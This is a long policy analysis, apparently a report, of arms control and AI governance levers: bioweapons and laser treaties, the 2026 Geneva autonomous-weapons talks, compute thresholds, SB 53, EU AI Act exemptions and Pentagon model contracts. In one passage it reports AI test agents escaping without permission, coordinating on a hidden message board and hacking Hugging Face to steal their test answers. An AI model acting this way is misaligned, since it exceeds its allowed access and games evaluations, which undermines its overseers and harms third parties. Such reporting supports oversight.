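
The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bases its ban on purpose. It forbids microbes and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The Soviet Union helped to create the treaty and then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States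 rejected their draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

Even so, no government now admits to having biological weapons, and an army that wanted them would have to hide the work from its own public and its allies. The treaty has helped by making these weapons shameful, but it gives a nervous government little assurance about what its rivals are doing.

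Some of the difference between the two treaties comes from politics. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty just after the Cold War, when inspections had become much more acceptable, and the chemical industry helped to design them. Some also comes from the materials. Chemical warfare takes tonnes of material, so the quantities a plant declares are useful to inspectors. But a state can destroy its anthrax before inspectors arrive and grow more from a small sample afterwards, in fermenters like those used to make vaccines.

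Forbidden AI software, like anthrax, is easy to hide from inspectors, because an army can delete it before an inspection and reload it on the same computers in minutes. A ban on a use of AI would therefore probably resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, at least at first, with a clear prohibition and weak checks. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a government could gain by cheating. Biological weapons act slowly and can infect the army that releases them, so many governments can tolerate some uncertainty about whether their rivals have them. They would find it harder to tolerate the same uncertainty about drones that might win a battle.

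### A ban agreed before wide use

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to rely on them. The ban is a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and incendiary weapons. It forbids armies to use lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but sets no limit on a laser's power. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy for a moment, and the ban did not affect eye surgery.

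This wording avoided a mistake that governments had made with poison gas. In 1899 they banned gas delivered by projectiles, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters instead. A rule based on a weapon's purpose is harder to evade by changing the design. Scharre and Lamberth recommend such rules for new technologies, since diplomats are bad at predicting how a weapon will develop.

The ban on blinding lasers has worked well so far, but it was a fairly easy case. Dazzling a soldier is nearly as useful as blinding one, so armies lost little. They would lose more by giving up autonomous weapons, which can keep attacking after the enemy has jammed the link to a human pilot. It is also harder to tell from a weapon's design how an army intends to use it when the same drone can have one setting that waits for an operator's approval and another that doesn't.

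A weapon is easier to ban before armies depend on it, but that advantage is disappearing. Activists say that in some conflicts armies have already used drones that can strike on their own, though not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

### How could rivals check a rule about software?

An army can change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave, and Lamberth and Scharre consider two remedies. Devices on the weapon could alert inspectors to any change in the code, or manufacturers could build the permitted code into the chips so that nobody could alter it. Constant monitoring is also risky, because an ordinary update on the eve of a war might set off an alarm and convince the other side that its enemy was cheating.

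States could instead ban something visible. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software steers them. Cold War treaties did much the same by banning whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because it was hard to tell from outside which ones were nuclear. But armies would also have to give up weapons nobody objects to, and few would agree to that after watching the war in Ukraine.

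A rule might cover visible behaviour, which is close to Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, navies could agree on how far autonomous ships must stay from other vessels and how armed ones must signal before firing. Other navies could see whether a ship followed these rules, whatever software it ran. This would not work for AI used in an office, such as a program that recommends targets or advises a president on a nuclear launch. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest limiting the computing power that AI needs, which would affect civilian developers too.

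Several weapons bans work without formal inspections. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, for example, instead require members to report on destroying their stockpiles. The lack of a good test for AI would seriously weaken a ban on particular uses, but it doesn't mean states could never agree to such a ban.

### The talks in Geneva

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the convention that produced the laser ban. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The members disagree mostly about whether new rules should be legally binding.

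On September 5, 2026, an expert group agreed on a non-binding text setting out the elements of a possible agreement. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text defines these weapons, so at least one problem that people often call hopeless proved manageable. But Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* quotes the director of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, as saying that states had "substantially diluted" three years' work in the last hours. The United States wanted flexibility in the passages on human judgment.

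American and Russian delegates deleted a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*. The requirement would have covered software that picks buildings for an officer to approve, as well as robots that fire by themselves. It would not have specified how long the officer must spend on the check.

In October, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The previous year's vote was 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities are large, but a government gives up nothing by voting for a resolution, and fewer were ready to demand a treaty. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 states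 backed binding rules in Geneva in November.

The November meeting was a five-day conference to review the whole convention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on a set of rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and blames both governments, but the account is unusually detailed.

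Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". By Friday afternoon, delegates were looking at a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 a.m. the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

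The conference accepted that version on November 21. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend what legal form it should take, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reports. It may become a binding protocol or a set of recommendations, and any member can still block it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

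### Who wants what

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to international law, and Israel also opposed binding rules. RBC-Ukraine reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russians were dragging out the discussion in bad faith, while the Americans were looking for a statement that everyone could accept. Although the United States and Russia get most of the blame for resisting binding rules, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement.

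China, Ukraine and Iran were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China's position may not constrain it much, because in a 2018 paper it described the weapons it considered unacceptable so narrowly that hardly any army would want to build them. Among other features, these weapons would be impossible to stop once they had started.

Some opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough because it already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Supporters reply that these rules depend on a person's judgment, and the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Both sides accept that the law applies, but they disagree on whether a commander can obey it by judging the situation beforehand and then letting the weapon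 choose its target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a guardian of the laws of war, sides with the supporters. According to Anews, it wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Three days before the vote, the ICRC warned in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) that states had to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

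The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would be easier to agree on than its proposed ban on weapons that target people. Commanders already have reason to avoid weapons whose effects they can't predict, so militaries would give up little by accepting a ban, much as they did with blinding lasers. Weapons that target soldiers could be very useful, so banning them would be a real sacrifice. That ban would also need careful drafting, because a drone that attacks only tanks still kills the crews inside.

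### Promises without a treaty

In 2023 the United States also launched a non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. They pledged to test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves, but the declaration does not ban any particular use. Lamberth and Scharre think that American policy statements like this one can influence what other states regard as normal but will not constrain them.

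The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the one from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the statement, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

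The most promising informal commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Neither country can see whether the other is complying, but neither has much reason to cheat. A leader gains little by letting software start a nuclear war and could lose everything if the software made a mistake. One worrying exception is that a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders may want a system that retaliates without them.

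Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons don't necessarily want the UN to hold them to it. In 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 118 to 9 for a resolution on the risks of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations. Russia, Israel, North Korea and France were among the nine that voted against it. France had already promised, with the United States and Britain, to keep humans in control of decisions about using these weapons, so it is very unlikely that France opposed the resolution because it wants machines to make those decisions.

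The United States said in Geneva that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at a recent Asia-Pacific summit, but it still declined a binding treaty. An agreement between two powers would at least involve fewer parties, which helped the Americans and Soviets agree on complicated missile limits during the Cold War.

### Why is there still no treaty?

Delegates had agreed on a definition in September, and they spent the last night of the November talks arguing about whether to "negotiate", so technology did not directly stop the talks. If they had all wanted a treaty, they might later have got stuck on how to verify compliance, but they never reached that stage. Technology has contributed indirectly by making the weapons more useful, which makes armies less willing to give them up.

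The result was much weaker than most states wanted because of the consensus rule. RBC-Ukraine notes that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. But states agreed on the laser ban under the same rule. No major power cared enough about blinding lasers to block that ban, but at least two cared enough about autonomous weapons to block a stronger result.

Supporters could avoid the rule by negotiating through the General Assembly or at a conference of their own. Campaigners against landmines took the second route and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth counted that treaty as largely successful, though they quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can be called successful if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. Since they wrote, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania,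 which all border Russia, have decided to leave the treaty because they think they may need mines against an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably put some pressure on those powers, but its members would face the same choice between staying in the treaty and having a weapon they might need.

That leaves a lack of will as the main cause. A European diplomat said as much in Geneva, and it fits the behaviour of the governments that prefer non-binding rules and choose to use Russia's veto as an excuse. But will can change. Most of the major powers agreed to ban the use of poison gas in 1925, seven years after a war in which it had killed tens of thousands of soldiers. They were no better able to inspect chemical plants than before the war, but they had learned how little gas could help them win and what it was like to face it.

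## What levers could shape AI development as a whole?

Governments that can't agree on what armies may do with AI could still try to influence the models before armies get them. Companies and governments make several decisions between the sale of a chip and the release of a model, and each one is a lever that can affect how the model turns out or who can use it. For people worried about military use, a lever is most useful if it still works after a defence ministry copies the model onto a closed network, where the developer can't reach it.

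### Advanced chips

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each good that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The governments that host the chip companies can therefore influence who trains large models. The United States has used this power against China. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply chip-making machines, joined the United States in 2023.

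Belfield suggests that governments use the same power at home, by letting a company gather huge numbers of chips only if it follows safety rules. American controls so far apply mainly to exports, so they put little pressure on the companies that train most frontier models.

A chip shortage weakens every model trained during it, including any that an army copies. But it doesn't affect existing models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Under the export controls on China, buyers also got around the shortage through smugglers, rented data centres and domestically made chips.

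Chips are still easier to trace than software. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that small numbers of chips are no cause for alarm, since several American universities have 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100s for research. It favours monitoring where chips accumulate and remotely switching off suspicious clusters. In 2024, the think tank found that this would need hardware features that chips did not yet have.

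### Large training runs

A government could require developers to report large training runs, or get permission for them, before starting. Regulators use training compute as a rough substitute for what a model can do, because they often can't find that out until after training.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so in 90 days one chip performs 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 90, or about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. To finish in that time, the developer would need about 32,000 chips.

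If each chip draws 700 watts, as an H100 can, the chips alone need about 22 megawatts, nearly as much as 20,000 American homes. The developer has to buy or rent the chips, house them in large buildings and arrange the electricity, so suppliers, power companies and many employees will know about the project. The developer could use half as many chips for twice as long, but that doesn't help much, because at that rate a university with 300 chips would need 26 years.

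The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which about 3,200 of the same chips would reach in 90 days. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of these models. California's law does not require advance notice of a training run, and neither law requires a developer to get permission to train.

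Belfield describes how reporting could gradually become licensing. Developers would first have to submit a case that a training run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear power stations do. Later they might need a regulator's approval before a run, as companies do before a rocket launch. To detect unreported runs, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in large data centres. A late response might mean that the chip was being used for one.

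Refusing a licence would be a powerful measure because it would keep the model from both civilians and soldiers. A report does not affect copies of the model, but it gives a government time to ask questions before any exist.

Outsiders often can't tell which models exceed a threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that only three of the models Epoch AI was tracking in May 2026 exceeded 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5). About fifteen fell between 10^25 and 10^26. The top group did not include Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed the White House in April. The list may therefore be short as much because companies disclose little as because the threshold is high.

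### Why compute thresholds are getting weaker

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, and better algorithms cut that to a third each year (an illustrative rate).

| Years from now | Training compute needed (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Which threshold does it exceed? |
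|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | 64,000 | California's and the EU's |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 21,000 | The EU's |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 7,100 | The EU's |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 2,400 | Neither |

After three years, a model with the same dangerous ability falls below both thresholds, and a much smaller data centre can train it. Faster chips further reduce the number of machines needed. Lowering the threshold every year would keep such models covered, but would also cover more and more ordinary ones.

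Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many places. If they divided the 32,000 chips among 32 sites, each site would have 1,000 and look like an ordinary data centre. The chips would have to exchange results over long distances, which slows training unless the developer finds a method that needs fewer exchanges. The law would still apply to the total, but an inspector would have to discover that the 32 sites were working on the same model. Belfield concedes that better algorithms or distributed training would greatly weaken the case for regulating by compute.

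Thresholds also don't count the computing power that people use to run a model after training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a computer system in one attempt out of 100. If its user runs 300 independent attempts and tests each result, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. The text of California's law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but not repeated runs like these. A defence ministry with its own copy of a model and plenty of chips could therefore get much more out of it than the model's training compute suggests.

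Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that California's threshold would miss DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones. New York's legislators tried to cover small models made by distillation but dropped the provision from the final law. CSIS points out that the provision would still have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

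Legislators can plan for such changes. The European Commission can designate a model as risky even if it is below 10^25 FLOP. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. This is slower than the European method but leaves the decision with elected representatives. A compute threshold is still better for finding the biggest projects than for deciding which models are dangerous.

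### What models learn to do

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. They mostly choose these tasks themselves, and some publish their rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" in which models follow the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI did not want its own view of what is good for society to determine which instructions models obey, because the company would then be judging moral questions for everyone.

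In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the Model Spec around five values. Their foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model following this approach would probably do most of what a defence ministry asked, unless the request crossed one of OpenAI's limits.

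Training a model to refuse certain uses is one of the few levers that act directly on the weights. If a company trained a model never to choose human targets, a copy on a military network would also refuse, even though the company could not see the request. But a ministry that can fine-tune its copy may be able to remove the refusal with little effort. It can also ask for a special version or buy a different model. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a company's refusals may even give the Pentagon grounds to exclude it.

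Legislators have mostly avoided this lever. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. Their prohibitions apply to how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as to what a system can do. California requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but lets the companies decide what those uses and restrictions are.

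Outsiders can test whether a model behaves as its developer promised, but they can't easily check promises about the developer's intentions in training it. The Model Spec contains both kinds of promises.

### Testing before release

Before release, a developer can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, breaks into computer systems or evades human control. These tests are useful only if somebody is willing to change or delay the model when the results are bad, and at present that is usually the developer.

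The EU's rules give public officials the most power. Companies whose models were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. These powers apply wherever the company is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Rules on how the Commission gets access to models and appoints outside experts took effect on August 10, according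 to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

California's law, SB 53, relies more on public disclosure. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must follow its plan, publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that the law sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain what they do. A company with an undemanding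 plan could therefore comply quite easily.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Illinois also requires an independent assessment, while California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The European code requires outside evaluation too. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". However, the code excuses companies that can't find suitable experts or whose model resembles one already considered safe.

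The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. After Mythos appeared, White House officials considered requiring such tests, but the executive order in June created only a voluntary scheme.

If a developer finds a dangerous weakness and retrains the model to remove it, military copies of the retrained model will have the fix too. But the developer's filters and monitoring run on its servers, so a ministry that runs the model on its own machines won't have them unless it builds its own.

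Testing can itself be dangerous. Between June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a software flaw, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the company Hugging Face to try to steal the answers to their test. Mission Local (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a secret message board that some of them had set up, and 700 joined the attack. A California official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law mainly covers incidents that injure or kill people, and it covers models deceiving their developers only outside tests designed to provoke deception.

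European law has a similar gap, because it exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the Act does not apply during testing but does if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic may dispute that. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against them in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but so far has only requested information.

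### Who gets the weights

Developers decide whether to publish a model's weights or keep them secret, which also means protecting them from theft. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to protect those models, and California requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights. Neither bans a company from publishing its weights.

Good security makes it harder for a foreign army to steal a model, but it doesn't stop the developer's own government from getting a copy under a contract. It may even bring the developer and the government closer, because companies might need help from their country's intelligence agencies to reach the security levels meant to stop hostile states. Those are the top levels of the five that the research organisation RAND describes. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal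 gangs and disloyal employees.

No one can control a model once it is published. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the later state laws includes the shutdown requirement. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says "the genie is out of the bottle" because so many models are available for anyone to download.

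Governments can act quickly while a model remains on its developer's servers. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The order did not change the models themselves.

### Liability and fines

Legislators can also make developers pay for the harm their models cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, even about dangers that no regulator has thought of. But courts would usually decide who was responsible long after the harm, and a company might not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

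Since the dispute over California's SB 1047, American state bills have put less emphasis on liability and more on transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The remaining penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, or 3 per cent.

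Liability falls on the developer, so it might still influence how a company trains a model it knows an army will copy. But people harmed in a war can rarely sue successfully. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling also protects contractors that build equipment to the government's detailed specifications. A company that sold the Pentagon its ordinary commercial model might not qualify for that protection, since the government did not design it.

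### Have these rules changed what developers do?

Chip controls have clearly changed what companies do. Nvidia redesigned its chips several times to meet American rules, and Moonshot gave up a data-centre deal. It is much harder to find a model that a developer trained differently, delayed or withdrew because of the EU's AI Act or California's law.

The European Commission says it has held technical discussions with developers to improve how they assess and reduce risks, but it doesn't name any resulting changes. It sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The requests included questions about how companies prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they follow the evaluators' advice, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement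 starts with AI lab security requests*. Such requests may make companies more careful, but the Commission has had the power to issue them for only four months.

Developers' published plans closely match what the new laws require. This is weak evidence that the laws changed anything, because the major developers had already begun publishing such plans voluntarily, according to the text of SB 53. CSIS concludes that company practice and law developed together, and that many of the same experts and companies were involved in both. In August 2026, the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

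Voluntary promises have a mixed record. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, found in 2025 that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but limited them to 18 days of events, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

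Even a company that complies might change its paperwork instead of its model. According to Schwab and colleagues, some researchers think a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write longer documents for Europe. Others reply that the European code requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would cost too much. European rules could affect the Pentagon's copy of a model only if the second group is right.

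### Cost, power and speed

One common objection is cost. Each American state can define a frontier model differently, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that compliance will get harder if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions. The foundation suggests that states follow the same national and international standards. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere they operate, so they would need fewer separate procedures. Belfield adds that compliance would cost little compared with training, and that a compute threshold spares small companies. This is fairly convincing for publishing a safety plan but less so for licensing, because a delay of several months could cost a developer far more than the paperwork.

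These levers could also concentrate power. Licensing could protect the biggest companies from new competitors, and OpenAI called for licences in 2023. Licensing would also let a government that commands an army decide who may build the most capable models. Supporters can reply that training costs have already left only a handful of companies at the frontier, and that published plans, outside evaluators and whistleblower protections let other people see what they are doing. SB 53 also provides for a public computing cluster, if the state funds it, so that more researchers can do advanced work. But these measures make power more visible without doing much to reduce it. They are also less useful for secret work, because SB 53 lets developers remove information from their published documents to protect national security.

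Critics also argue that any rule legislators write will become outdated as AI advances. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and therefore recommends starting with mandatory transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) similarly defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better laws later. Legislating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

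The Hugging Face attack suggests that transparency laws can fall behind too. It was one of the most alarming incidents so far, but SB 53's definition of a serious incident did not cover it, less than a year after Newsom signed the law. This gap did at least lead to proposals for a stronger law. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for strengthening SB 53, and on November 18 California published recommendations that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

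Regulators also need enough experts to keep up. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that only 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. More staff would help the office use its existing powers, but most of those powers concern models on the European market, which does not include a copy inside a defence ministry.

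## Would general AI rules change what armed forces do?

General AI laws usually exempt armed forces. This is a serious objection to shaping AI development as a whole, because people who worry about armies could spend years getting a law passed that no army has to obey. The exemptions are broad, but they mostly cover how armies use AI, and developers make many of the choices that determine how a model behaves before any army has a copy.

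### What do the exemptions cover?

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, in the text from the Council of the European Union, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries, whether or not the system has been modified for military use.

*Recital 24* of the Act's preamble covers programs with both military and civilian uses. A program sold to both police and soldiers must comply with the Act, but the soldiers' use of it is exempt. An army's use of an ordinary civilian program in war is also exempt. If a military program is later used for civilian work, whoever uses it there must make it comply. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that checking compliance at that point is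 too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected data and trained the models.

The exclusion names only AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a targeting program, and not the general-purpose models inside them. Other parts of Article 2 mention models separately. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company takes on the duties for general-purpose models when it places one on the EU market. A developer that sells a powerful model to European businesses therefore has to evaluate it and reduce its risks, even if an army buys it too. These duties don't apply to a special version that a developer makes for the Pentagon and never offers in Europe. It is less clear whether they apply to a model that a developer sells only to European defence ministries. The ministries would probably cite another sentence in Article 2(3),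 which protects member states' powers over national security.

The AI convention of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, excludes national defence completely. Countries that join may also exempt activities that protect national security, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. According to the convention's explanatory report, the drafters took the defence clause from the organisation's founding statute, which keeps defence out of its work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

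Similar exemptions appear across the EU and the nineteen other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined in August 2026, which is partly why they left defence out of their counts. Governments also often don't publish their rules on military AI, so researchers can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. Removing the exemptions might not change much in most of these jurisdictions, because only 22 per cent of the civilian provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

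EU governments had a legal reason to insist on their exemption, because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Recital 24 also calls international law a more appropriate framework for lethal force. That reason is less convincing, because the laws of war restrict whom a commander may attack but don't require developers to test their models or report failures.

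Governments also have practical reasons. A regulator that tests a targeting system learns how to fool it, and an army at war won't want to wait months for a certificate. These are good arguments for secret inspections and quick decisions, but not for having no outside checks. The Government Accountability Office already reviews the Pentagon's AI projects.

The European exemption may also be narrower than it looks. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, points out that the EU's top court can review a national security measure if it imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. Vogiatzoglou also warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. For example, software used to scan a railway station for terrorists may later be used to look for pickpockets.

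### What does an army inherit from a civilian model?

An army that buys a commercial model gets the results of its training, including its flaws. Suppose a model misstates a fact in 2 of every 100 summaries, and its developer halves that rate because European regulators require a fix. A targeting staff that uses the model to summarise 5,000 reports a month will then get about 50 faulty summaries instead of 100, even though the EU AI Act doesn't apply to it. The staff wants accurate summaries, so it has no reason to undo the fix. It may benefit less if its reports are full of radio slang and code names that the developer never tested.

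Refusals are different, because an army may want to remove them, and some developers already make versions of their models that refuse less. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Claude Gov refuses less often when it handles classified information and went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Analysts who read secret documents need the model to refuse less with that material, but this doesn't imply that it will help with everything else.

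Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported in February that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from the models they offered the Pentagon, but it is unclear which ones. At that time OpenAI was offering the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its standard safeguards. By September the Pentagon had ChatGPT Mil, which TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* describes as a custom variant. The Pentagon announced routine uses for it, such as working with long documents, and OpenAI may have changed how it handles data more than which requests the model refuses.

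The Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from OpenAI. The news site The Intercept sued for contract records under freedom of information law, and Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one document included a request for "minimal refusal rates". According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, a Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it.

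OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders can't check. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards, though it could mean something as limited as the change in Claude Gov. The document is much better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what it got. Other suppliers now have more reason to agree to such requests, because the D.C. Circuit has treated trained refusals as a possible supply chain risk.

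General rules are therefore most likely to change military AI when the army wants the same thing as the regulator.

### Language models in war games

General rules might reduce the danger of escalation, since armies presumably don't want AI advice that leads them into an accidental war. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in simulated conflicts. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, but researchers have since tested newer ones.

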